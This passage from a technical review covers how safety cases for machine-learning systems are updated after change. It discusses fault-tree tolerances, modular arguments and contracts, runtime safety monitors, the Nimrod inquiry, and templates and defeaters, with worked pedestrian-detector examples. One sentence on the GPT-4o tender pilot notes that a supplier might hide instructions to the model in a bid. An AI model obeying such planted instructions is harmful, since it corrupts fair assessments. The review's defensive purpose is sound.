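Third, the reviewers found that guidance on updating a case covers few kinds of change. Seven approaches recommend verifying the system again after certain changes but do not explain what to do if the result is negative. The reviewers also found no approach that handles a change to a contextual assumption, so an engineer has to check by hand every argument that depends on it. This is a serious gap for learned systems, whose test results rely heavily on assumptions about data and operating conditions.

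### How much change can a claim tolerate?

SANESAM is an attempt to calculate safety margins before anything changes. In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate explain that it starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make the system fail. Each component failure has an estimated probability, and the system failure has a maximum acceptable one. Engineers calculate how far they can raise the probability of one component failure before the system exceeds its limit. They express this tolerance as

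(p_max − p_now) / p_now,

where p_now is the current probability and p_max is the highest the system can tolerate. The component with the smallest tolerance is the most sensitive.

Developers then choose the components most likely to change, record the tolerance of each in a contract, and attach the contract to the relevant part of the safety argument. If a new component stays within its tolerance, they update only the recorded probability. Otherwise, they use the contract to find which claims to re-examine.

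Jaradat and Bate illustrate this with an aircraft braking system that has two control channels. Each channel fails with a probability of about 0.000217, so the probability that both fail is about 0.000000047. Adding the other causes brings the total to 0.0000015, against a limit of 0.000033. On these figures, the failure probability of the electronics in one channel could rise almost a thousandfold, from 0.00015 to about 0.145, without the total exceeding the limit, because the other channel would still work. This calculation assumes that only this component gets worse, that its failures remain independent of others, and that the logic of the fault tree stays the same. The sample contract beside the fault tree lists these conditions, although it uses different thresholds.

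Jaradat and Bate concede that the technique is less useful for software because engineers struggle to estimate its failure probability. They plan to apply it to timing instead. The same arithmetic works for any measured quantity with a limit, even when no component failure rate is available. In the reactor case, the analysed response time could rise by 85% before reaching 5 seconds. Suppose tests show that the pedestrian detector misses 0.4 pedestrians per 1,000, against a limit of 1, and takes 0.16 seconds to report each one, against a limit of 0.2. The miss rate could rise by 150% but the delay by only 25%, so the claim about delay is more sensitive.

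A developer who knows a claim's tolerance still does not know how much the next version's results will change. A manufacturer can often estimate the reliability of a new electronic part before fitting it, but *Transfer Assurance* warns that it may be impossible to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect a learned component. The developer has to retrain and test the detector before comparing the result with the tolerance. Sensitivity analysis can therefore show which tests to run first, but it does not justify skipping the others.

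Multiplying failure probabilities is also risky for learned components because their failures may not be independent. A detector that misses a person in one video frame will often miss the same person in the next. And some assumptions have no obvious probability, such as the assumption that the pedestrians in the test images resemble those in the operating area.

Two proposals try to make more of the argument measurable. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) converts each item of evidence into a metric or a logical formula that software can check. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022), Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues address part of the gap that the 2021 review found. Their tool analyses how a change in the inputs a component must handle affects its datasets and performance requirements, then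 recommends a response. They demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

### What engineers do in practice

Few engineers seem to have had such tools when researchers last surveyed a large group of them. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues report 97 valid responses, collected in 2013 and 2014, from people in 28 countries and 16 fields, most commonly aerospace. The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly through online groups, and the survey does not single out machine learning.

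Of those who answered the question, 56% analysed the effects of changes to safety cases entirely by hand. The figure was 32% for source code and 68% for assumptions and operating conditions, the highest for any kind of document. De la Vara and colleagues find this worrying because poor handling of changed assumptions contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Half of the respondents said they lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects. More experienced respondents reported almost as many difficulties as others.

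De la Vara and colleagues also conclude from the survey that many practitioners might not be managing the evolution of their safety cases adequately. A safety case refers to many other documents, so it ought to change often, yet 29% of respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few of their projects or none. The researchers draw this conclusion even though some teams may have written the case only after the other documents were stable, and some changes may not have mattered.

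*Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) is based on interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. Before changing the code, developers there fill in a form where they record, among other things, which documents need updating and which tests they must repeat. The forms become part of the safety case. Engineers averaged about one analysis a week and spent 50 to 100 hours a year on them, though estimates of the time a typical analysis takes ranged from five minutes to two days.

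Several engineers struggled to see why the forms were necessary. One said that even a quick analysis took an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste". Another admitted, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not", and had no way to check them. The engineers generally found it easier to identify affected code than affected requirements and tests. A safety case can therefore contain a complete set of forms based on doubtful judgements.

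### How small changes add up

Several "no impact" decisions can each be reasonable when made and still leave the case unsupported. In the aircraft brakes example, suppose engineers fit cheaper electronics in one channel, with a higher failure probability of 0.05. This is within the tolerance of 0.145, and the system stays below its limit. A year later, another team fits the same electronics in the other channel after checking the change against the original tolerance, and it passes again. The probability that both channels fail is now about 0.0025, roughly 76 times the limit for the whole system. The original tolerance applies only if no other component gets worse, a condition the second team overlooked. An extended version, SANESAM+, divides the available margin among several components, but it helps only if engineers recalculate the tolerances after each change.

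Retraining can use up a margin more gradually. Suppose version 3 of the pedestrian detector misses 0.5 pedestrians per 1,000 and each new version misses 0.1 more. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, each increase may look like chance, but the sixth retraining takes the detector past its limit of 1 per 1,000. Comparing every version with the limit and with the last fully reviewed version would reveal the trend.

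Even careful engineers make some mistakes. If an engineer makes 50 "no impact" decisions in a year, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 36%.

Judging each component separately can also hide a problem. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a learned vehicle controller together with a safety monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that further training could make the controller itself safer but the vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective. In an invented example, an old controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 95, leaving 5. A retrained controller makes only 20, but they are harder to detect and the same monitor catches 12, leaving 8. An engineer who assessed the two components separately would see a better controller and an unchanged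 monitor, and could miss the increase in uncaught errors.

Kelly and McDermid's notes could help here if engineers reviewed them together from time to time. A reviewer could look for several decisions that rely on the same margin, or for an old decision whose reason no longer holds. In the reactor case, engineers would need to recheck the note that relies on the 2.4-second test as soon as anyone changed the processor or the program.

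## Can a case be divided so that a change stays in one part?

An engineer tracing the effects of a change through an undivided case has no obvious place to stop. Dividing the case into argument modules is meant to provide one. Each module contains stated claims that the other modules can rely on. If those claims still hold after a change, the engineer can leave the other modules alone. How well this works depends on how well the stated claims cover what the other modules rely on.

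### Modules and the claims they share

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector divides the vehicle's safety case into three modules, one each for the whole vehicle, the detector and the brakes. The vehicle module contains the claim that the vehicle has room to stop for pedestrians. That claim relies on the detector recognising them, but the argument about recognition is in the detector module.

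GSN's symbol for this situation is the away goal. The author places it in the vehicle module, where it repeats the detector's claim word for word and names the module that supports it. The author may not develop the claim further there, so its supporting argument stays in one place. Similar symbols repeat context and evidence from other modules. An author who draws an away goal also asserts that the two claims apply under compatible conditions.

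Authors mark an element as public if other modules may use it. A module's interface consists of its public elements and any claims that need support from outside the module. In the detector module, the claims about recognition (G2) and delay (G3) would be public, and the test results could be private. The developer could then replace the test results without altering anything that another module cites. A supplier can also keep elements private to protect trade secrets.

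The SCSC standard, however, requires the interface to include every context element and assumption that applies to a public claim, including inherited ones. The assumption that the test images resemble pedestrians in the operating area (A1) therefore has to be public. Otherwise, whoever writes the vehicle module could rely on the detector without knowing where the developer had collected the images.

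### Joining modules with a contract

Away goals are simple, but they tie modules closely together. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues call them "hard-wired" links in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (2007). If engineers reorganise the detector module and its public claim changes, they have to edit the vehicle module too. With a contract, the vehicle module refers only to the contract, which names the supporting claim. The engineers then update the contract and leave the vehicle module as it is.

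A contract can be a table or, if the match between the claims needs justifying, a small GSN argument of its own. SCSC recommends four steps for writing one:

1. Find a public claim in one module that fully or partly supports a claim in the other.
2. Check that the two claims apply under compatible conditions.
3. Check that every element one module cites from the other exists.
4. Check that the supporting claims are sufficient.

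SCSC illustrates the second step with a claim that must hold seven days a week and a supporting argument that covers only Monday to Friday. This mismatch makes the contract invalid, however good the weekday evidence is. Other mismatches are harder to spot, such as a test computer whose processor speed differs from the product's. Engineers can compare only the conditions that have been recorded, and SCSC concedes that deciding which ones to record is extremely difficult for a complex system.

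Citing version numbers can also undo the benefit of modules. If each module's document cites the exact version of every module it relies on, a new version of one module forces new versions of those that cite it. SCSC suggests listing the versions in a single overarching document instead.

### Making the cost of a change match its size

Fenn and her co-authors wrote for the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies that included BAE Systems. The companies had found that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The companies wanted the cost of recertification to depend on the size and complexity of the change instead.

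In the group's Modular Software Safety Case process, engineers first list the changes they expect during the system's life, such as new customer requirements or obsolete hardware, and select the most important. They then divide the software into blocks so that these changes affect as few blocks as possible. Each block gets its own argument module.

For each block, the engineers record what it guarantees and what it depends on. A guarantee holds only if all its dependencies do. Each dependency must match a guarantee from another block, which has dependencies of its own, so the records form a chain. After a change, the engineers identify the affected guarantees and dependencies, rebuild the affected modules, join them to the rest and assess the complete case.

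The last step is necessary because a module about one block often contains no claim about safety. It may contain only the claim that the block delivers a certain value in a certain format. The argument that this prevents an accident exists only once the modules are combined.

The UK Ministry of Defence paid the group to try the approach on the software of an aircraft's mission computer. The group wrote a modular case alongside the conventional one, so the aircraft project did not depend on the experiment. Fenn and colleagues conclude that a modular case is feasible for this kind of system. The trial did not show that later changes would cost less, because the group was still developing its method for recertifying only the affected parts.

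They also give five criteria for deciding whether modules are worthwhile: the changes the engineers expect, the scope for reusing parts, the modularity of the design, the cooperation of suppliers, and the size and complexity of the system. Modules require more analysis at the start, which may never prove worthwhile for a small system. A pedestrian detector on its own is probably too small and simple to justify them, but a whole vehicle might be large and complex enough.

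### The process applied to a truck's fuel gauge

In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2015), Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied the main steps to a system that Scania had built for its trucks. The software uses a float in the tank to estimate how much fuel is left, corrects for the truck's movement, and warns the driver when the level falls below 7% of capacity. Errors are dangerous because a truck that runs out of fuel may stop unexpectedly and lose its power steering and brakes.

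The example used a hypothetical change to a real system. Engineers would add a display of how far the truck could travel before running out of fuel. To make room for the new calculation, they would merge the low-fuel warning into the part of the program that estimates the fuel level. The example had five argument modules.

| Module | Effects that the study lists |
|---|---|
| Hazard mitigation | None |
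| Software safety requirements | Two claims, because the way the software meets these requirements has changed |
| Fuel estimation | None |
| Low-fuel warning | The entire module, which merges with another |
| Software integration tests | A claim about internal interfaces, everything beneath it, and two out-of-date items of evidence |

The change was therefore only partly contained. The argument that an accurate gauge and a timely warning deal with the hazard still held, but the change affected three of the five modules and removed a boundary between two of them. The list of affected modules also looks incomplete. It omits the fuel-estimation module, which would now also have to guarantee the low-fuel warning, and the new distance calculation has no module.

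Jaradat and colleagues found that the official guidance presented the results of an impact analysis without explaining how to carry one out. They therefore added version labels to the records that match dependencies with guarantees, so that a program could find outdated evidence. They had not written such a program and did the checks by hand. They joined the modules with away goals, so the example did not test contracts, which are supposed to isolate modules better than away goals do. They also did not measure how much work the update took, so the study does not show whether the work was in proportion to the change.

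### A contract for the pedestrian detector

The table gives an invented contract for the vehicle with the pedestrian detector.

| Part of the contract | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim that needs support | The vehicle has room to stop for at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians |
| Shared assumptions | City streets in daylight, wet or dry but not icy; speed up to 30 km/h; clean camera lens |
| Guarantee of the detector | It recognises at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians before they are within 25 metres, and reports each one to the brake controller within 0.2 seconds |
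| Guarantee of the brakes | The vehicle stops within 20 metres of the point where the controller receives the report |

An engineer checks that the guarantees are sufficient by adding up the distances. At 30 km/h the vehicle travels about 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, then needs up to 20 metres to stop. The total of 21.7 metres is less than 25, which leaves a margin of 3.3 metres. The calculation also covers braking on wet roads, which the original eight-box diagram left out.

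Now the developer retrains the model. In tests under the stated conditions, version 4 recognises 99.95% of pedestrians and reports them within 0.16 seconds. The developer puts the new results in the detector module, and nobody has to reopen the other two modules.

Version 5 uses a larger network that takes 0.3 seconds, which breaks the contract. The vehicle would travel 2.5 metres before the report arrived, and the total would rise to 22.5 metres. The engineers can therefore relax the limit to 0.3 seconds and repeat the calculation in the vehicle module, but they still do not need to reopen the argument about the brakes.

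The contract saves less work than it may seem to, because the arguments about data, training and tests are all in the detector module. Nobody has to review the brakes again, but the developer still has to test the new model.

### When a change gets past the contract

Because learned models often have no explicit specification, other components may come to depend on undocumented features of their output. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, demonstrated this problem in a system for self-driving cars, where one model estimated depth from a pair of cameras and other models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians.

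The researchers replaced the depth model with one whose average error on its own test was 1.21 instead of 1.28, then retrained the detectors to use the new output. One pedestrian detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Another design scored almost the same as before on this measure, but its bird's-eye-view score fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The new depth model would still have met a contract that capped the average depth error at 1.28.

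The new depth model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the scores should have risen. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, and their noisier data probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the first detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

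Wu and colleagues also show that errors in two models can cancel out, so that correcting one makes the system worse. This could happen with the pedestrian detector. Suppose a brake controller aims to stop one metre short of each person but overshoots by 1.5 metres. Nobody notices because version 3 reports people as two metres nearer than they are. If version 4 reports their true positions, the vehicle will go half a metre past the person's position and hit them. Checking version 4 against the contract would not catch this because the contract does not cover the accuracy of positions.

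Engineers could add a limit on position errors, but only for components they know about. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) cites earlier research on "undeclared consumers", which are components that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. No contract covers them, so the effects of retraining are hard to limit.

Modules with separate contracts may still make the same errors if they share training data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each with precision and recall of 0.9, raises both to 0.991. (Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the sensor reports.) But if a type of object is missing from the training data, all the sensors may fail to recognise it. Retraining several detectors on one new dataset could make them more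 likely to fail together, even if each still met its own guarantee.

The developer could put the dataset in its own module and have each detector's module cite it as context. A fault in the labels would then cast doubt on all the detectors, as it should. The change would spread further through the case because the modules were always less independent than they appeared in the diagram.

**Guarantees that are only averages.** Suppose 95% of the pedestrians the vehicle meets are on dry streets and 5% are in the rain. The table shows how many each version misses per 1,000.

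| Version | Dry | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.89 |

Both versions meet the limit of 1 per 1,000, so version 4 satisfies the contract even though it misses far more people in the rain, when the vehicle also takes longer to stop. The average also depends on how often it rains. If the operator moved to a city where 10% of encounters happened in the rain, even version 3 would miss 1.16 per 1,000 and break its guarantee without any change to the model.

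Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night with little wind. The overall failure rate is then

Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation),

so engineers can see which situations contribute most to it. The researchers tested the method on YOLOv12, a later relative of the network in SMIRK. For the detection of people, they found that a single failure rate concealed weaknesses and gaps in the data for particular situations.

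Each guarantee also has an uncertainty, typically 2 / (n + 2) after n observations of success or failure. This is 0.2 after 8 observations in a situation and 0.001 after 1,998. Narrower situations hide less variation but leave fewer observations in each, and ten conditions with two possible values each would produce 1,024 situations. Herd and colleagues tried their contracts only on individual components and left combining components to future work.

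There is no general rule yet for deciding when an unchanged contract is enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* predicts that updates of this kind may need only local re-assurance, and lists developing such rules as a research task.

### A fixed monitor around a changing model

Engineers can rely less on the learned component by adding a small conventional program that monitors it and intervenes when necessary. One established form is the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system and a thoroughly verified one takes over under set conditions. The developer can then replace the high-performance controller without changing the verified one.

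Bloomfield and colleagues were not the first to propose monitors, but the template they wrote at the British consultancy Adelard sets out what a safety case for one must argue. It describes three kinds of guard:

- An environment guard looks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly, such as poor weather.
- A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the component, such as unusual activity in the network.
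- A behaviour guard checks whether inputs or outputs exceed fixed bounds.

When a guard detects a problem, a recovery function slows the vehicle, stops it or corrects its course. The template keeps machine learning out of the guards and recovery functions so that engineers can verify them by established methods. The main claim depends on the learned sensor, the guards and the recovery functions, and on an argument that they are safe in combination.

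For the pedestrian vehicle, the monitor could be a radar and a short program that brakes whenever a solid object comes within stopping distance. If the monitor prevents most collisions, the developer can make a weaker claim about the learned detector in the case. The developer could retrain the detector every month without changing the monitor's code, its tests or the argument about them.

This works only if engineers can define a safe and useful region of operation in simpler terms than the learned task. The monitor must also detect early enough that the system is about to leave that region. Distance to an obstacle meets these conditions fairly well, but the intention of someone on the pavement to step into the road does not, because the radar cannot observe intentions and no simple rule predicts them.

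The monitor may therefore miss errors that leave the system within its permitted bounds. Suppose the detector mistakes a person at the kerb for a post. The vehicle is within its speed limit and the radar detects nothing in its path, so no guard reacts. If the person then steps out within the stopping distance, the monitor brakes too late. Making the guards more sensitive might help, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that overzealous guards can make the wider system unsafe. A vehicle that brakes hard for a harmless metal plate may be hit from behind.

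The argument about the combination can also change even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians and the monitor catches 99% of all pedestrians in tests. If their failures are independent, the vehicle misses only 0.1 per 1,000. But the pedestrians the detector misses may also be hard for the radar to detect. If the monitor catches only 80% of them, the vehicle misses 2 per 1,000. Retraining can change this overlap, as in the study by Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, so the developer has to measure it again for each version.

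Some guards depend directly on the model. For example, developers can train a network to produce a confidence score with each prediction and have a guard act when the score is low. The score is not a probability, so engineers must find a suitable threshold by testing and recalibrate it after every change to the model. Another method makes small changes to the most influential parts of an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. This method does not rely on the network's internal design, so it suits models that developers update often, though it may still need evidence that its scores are valid. It is a poor guard against unfamiliar inputs because a network may give the same wrong answer to all the altered versions.

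Changes outside the model can also make the monitor obsolete. Bloomfield and colleagues mention degrading sensors and changing operating environments. A monitor designed around pedestrians may leave too little room for someone on an electric scooter, even if the retrained detector recognises scooters perfectly.

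## What makes a large case readable for its reviewers?

Even an up-to-date case with well-chosen modules can be hard to review, because anyone judging the whole system must still understand every module and how they fit together. A British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft shows what can happen when people approve a safety case without that understanding.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger came from design flaws that engineers had introduced between about 1969 and 1989.

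BAE Systems, a British aerospace company, carried out the first two phases of work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the inquiry's executive summary, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not disclose this at the handover meetings. These included Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

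A reader could therefore have found the problem in the documents. A clearer case would have made the open hazards easier to notice, but someone would still have had to look for them. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases. Many of the cases were long, repetitive and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft produced extra paper to justify their invoices. Staff at the Nimrod's own base did not know that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave also warned of "a false comfort in complexity", and had seen GSN diagrams several yards long.

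Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The cases should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that writers would examine why a system might be dangerous instead of setting out to show that it was safe. According to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases.

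Nimrod is a single failure, so it does not show how often safety cases fail. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* criticises a paper on safety cases for giving Nimrod much more space than it gives commentators with other views.

### An argument organised around the design

Companies rarely publish large assurance cases, but one is public for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. It is an argument that the collider's machine protection system will prevent unstable, high-energy beams from damaging the machine. Millet, Diemert and colleagues wrote it in about three months and validated it with CERN's experts. It has 509 nodes, which they call medium-sized. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, they contrast it with most public examples, which serve to introduce new techniques and rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified".

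*CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) organises its argument around how the design controls risk rather than around compliance with a standard. For the pedestrian detector, a compliance argument might be that the team completed every stage of AMLAS. A design argument would trace events from the camera image to the brakes and describe what could go wrong at each point. An engineer who knows the vehicle can check the design argument against that knowledge. Compliance arguments are easier to compare between systems, but a reader may learn little from one about how this vehicle could hit someone.

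The CERN work used Eliminative Argumentation, in which developers attach doubts, called defeaters, to each claim and then look for evidence that removes them. For example, if the test images omit wheelchair users, developers might doubt the claim that a detector recognises pedestrians, and keep that doubt visible until somebody tests the detector on images that include them. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Rees, Delgado and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CERN work identified 10 doubts that the source documentation did not detail. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) later used the case to test defeaters written by language models.

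Viger, Joyce and colleagues found that the cost of the case was negligible compared with that of developing the protection system. However, the four people who wrote it had considerable experience, and few systems are as expensive as a particle collider. These findings also concern writing the case more than reading it. At two minutes per node, reading 509 nodes once would take about 17 hours, not including the evidence.

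### Showing a reviewer less at a time

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed AdvoCATE, a software tool that can show large arguments in smaller pieces. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai describe a hierarchy in which a brief argument at one level stands for a more detailed one below. In the pedestrian detector's case, the top level might show only the claim that the vehicle can stop in time, supported by one box for recognition and one for delay. A manager could read that level, and a machine-learning specialist could open the recognition box to see the miss rate, the test results and the assumption about the images. Unlike adding a module boundary, closing a box changes only what the reader sees.

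AdvoCATE also lets authors attach metadata to each box, such as the hazard or component it concerns. Users can then query the argument and view only the matching parts. One reviewer of the detector might ask for everything that relies on dataset version 5, and another for every assumption about the weather. In the Nimrod's case, 40% of the hazards were open, and with suitable metadata a single query would have listed them.

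Hiding detail has risks. If the assumption that the test images resemble the operating area were inside a closed box, the manager who read only the top level would not see it. A query also finds only what the authors have written and labelled. The original eight-box diagram contained no claim about stopping on a wet road, so a query for "wet road" would return nothing, and a hurried reviewer might conclude that there was no problem. If specialists read only their own views, somebody still has to read the upper levels in full and look for gaps between the specialists' parts.

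Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation reduces the time and effort people spend understanding and evaluating arguments. They and their colleagues have used AdvoCATE on real projects with unmanned aircraft. That experience shows the tool is usable for such work, but not whether reviewers find more faults when they use it.

### A library of templates and its first use

Reviewers can also read faster when cases share a structure. Someone who has reviewed one AMLAS case knows where to find the justification for the test data in the next. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published a library meant to bring this benefit to a wider range of AI systems. It contains templates for complete cases and smaller patterns for recurring problems.

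One taxonomy for safety cases distinguishes claims that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system, from claims that it is safe within stated limits or because it lacks some ability. It sorts arguments into six categories and evidence into seven. Some types of argument belong to more than one category by design, so two authors could label the same argument differently. This makes the taxonomy easier to apply but less useful as a common language for reviewers.

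The four patterns cover risks that developers discover only through testing, comparisons where no correct answer exists, systems that change continually, and decisions based on several numerical thresholds. The pattern for changing systems compares each version with the one before.

The templates address weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in their review of 112 studies. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many did not state what made their evidence good enough, and at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. An author who uses the templates therefore has to state any comparator or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that require revalidation.

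The researchers applied the pattern for comparisons to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally, two people score each supplier's bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules without training on past decisions. A bid has no definitive correct score, so the claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

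Lee and colleagues base their conclusion that agencies can safely adopt the system on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments on average, and pairs of one person and the model in 2.8%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender out of 200. If each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, the sampling uncertainty in either rate is about two percentage points each way, roughly ten times the difference.

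The argument about the threshold is also weaker than it looks. The pattern requires a limit on how much worse the new process may be than the old one. Lee and colleagues instead compare the new process's rate, 2.8%, with a limit of 5%. A process with a rate of 4.9% would have passed this test despite being clearly less consistent than the human pairs.

Consistency is also only one of the properties in the claim. The researchers say they measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but they give no results for either. Their definition of risk also covers security, privacy and resilience, but they report no measurements of these. A person and a model could agree on an unfair score, and a supplier might hide instructions to the model in a bid. The study shows that the template can be filled in for a real type of system, but it does not establish the claim or test whether reviewers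 found the resulting case easier to assess.

### Sub-arguments that experts justify in advance

A pattern gives the author a structure, but the reviewer still has to decide each time whether that structure is sound. Assurance 2.0, an approach that builds on Claims-Arguments-Evidence, lets experts settle much of that question beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

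In this approach, a theory is a reusable sub-argument with its own justification. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a function in a computer program, which a programmer defines once and calls wherever it is needed. A theory includes preconditions for its use, the kinds of evidence the user must supply, and known defeaters.

Suppose testing specialists write a theory for claims that a detector misses no more than a certain share of pedestrians. One precondition is that the test images were not used in training. The required evidence is test results for the installed version. The defeaters include wrong labels and groups of people missing from the images. Anyone who uses the theory has to meet the precondition and supply the results. They also have to refute each defeater with evidence, or concede it and justify accepting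 the remaining risk.

Reusing a theory could save reviewers a lot of reading. If a theory has 30 boxes and a case uses it eight times, writing it out each time takes 240 boxes. A reviewer could read the 30 boxes once and check perhaps six items at each use, which makes 78. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that experts could certify theories in advance, leaving only the 48 items specific to the case. But a mistake in the theory would affect all eight uses and every other case that relied on it. The people who write a theory can list only the problems they know about, although Varadarajan and colleagues describe its defeaters as "exhaustively enumerated". This limitation matters most for new machine-learning methods, whose failures are the least familiar.

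Their software also colours claims green, amber or red to show how confident the case's authors are in them. The rule they prefer calculates the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about everything directly beneath it, so ten supporting claims with 1% doubt each leave 10% doubt about the claim above. The colours direct reviewers to places where many small doubts add up, which are easy to overlook in a large case. But the percentages are subjective judgements, so if an author is overconfident, the diagram will show too many claims in green.

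### Recording doubts and their answers

Reviewers also need to know which doubts the case's writers have already considered. If the case doesn't mention wheelchair users, for example, reviewers cannot tell whether its writers dealt with the problem or never thought of it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting such doubts, known as defeaters. Under these criteria, writers should record, among other things, who raised the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, why they dismissed it if they did, and what risk remains.

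A Defeater Card organises this information under six questions. The table summarises one of the researchers' examples, about a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight.

| Question | Information on the card | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim in doubt, the doubt and its source | The drone may not reliably detect hazards, because disagreement between its sensors makes it switch between "avoid" and "ignore"; found in simulations and test flights |
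| Why? | Reasoning, assumptions and severity | Combining sensors should improve reliability but can amplify shared errors; moderate to high severity |
| Who? | Contributors and their expertise | Specialists in safety, machine perception and regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency and stage of development | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud; 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where? | Component and operating conditions | The software that combines the sensors, in daytime flights with mixed visibility |
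| How? | Response, its limits and the remaining risk | Stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun; not possible on every aircraft; the drone may still miss hazards |

With the answers side by side, a reviewer can challenge them. The response deals with glare, but moving a camera cannot fix the radar clutter that the full card also mentions. The card also counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a 2-second limit, although a 1.6-second delay would be within that limit. The card's status is "Open", so reviewers should not treat the problem as solved.

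Authors keep the cards outside the diagram because this much detail would make the argument hard to read. The total material still grows. Each card has about two dozen fields, so 200 defeaters would need nearly 5,000 entries, although software could fill in some of them. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record minor doubts they can easily answer and omit serious ones. A long list of resolved cards would then make the scrutiny look more thorough than it was.

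### The risk of filling in boxes

Critics fear that any standard form encourages people to fill it in without thinking. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases in a repetitive, mechanical format, some of them prepared by secretaries at consultancies. If a template has a box for the claim that the test data are adequate, an author can write one sentence there and the diagram will look complete. A template also has no box for a problem its designers did not foresee. It could therefore have missed the hazard that was discovered only after the prostate cancer system was in use.

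Defenders of templates can cite Varadarajan and colleagues, who point out that without a template, a case's structure depends heavily on its author's expertise, which makes evaluation slow and open to bias. A standard structure can also expose a gap, because the reviewer knows what to expect. In the tender study, the claim includes fairness, so a reader who looks for the fairness results soon notices that they are missing.

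Better templates can also make empty answers less acceptable. Assurance 2.0 asks how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

Suppose 99% of adequate detectors pass a certain test, but so do 95% of inadequate ones. The measure is then about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), so a pass is almost no evidence that a detector is adequate. If only 5% of inadequate detectors passed, the measure would be about 3. A signed form stating that a review took place would usually score near zero, because people sign such forms for good and bad systems alike. However, somebody has to estimate these probabilities, and for a new kind of model there may be little to base them on.

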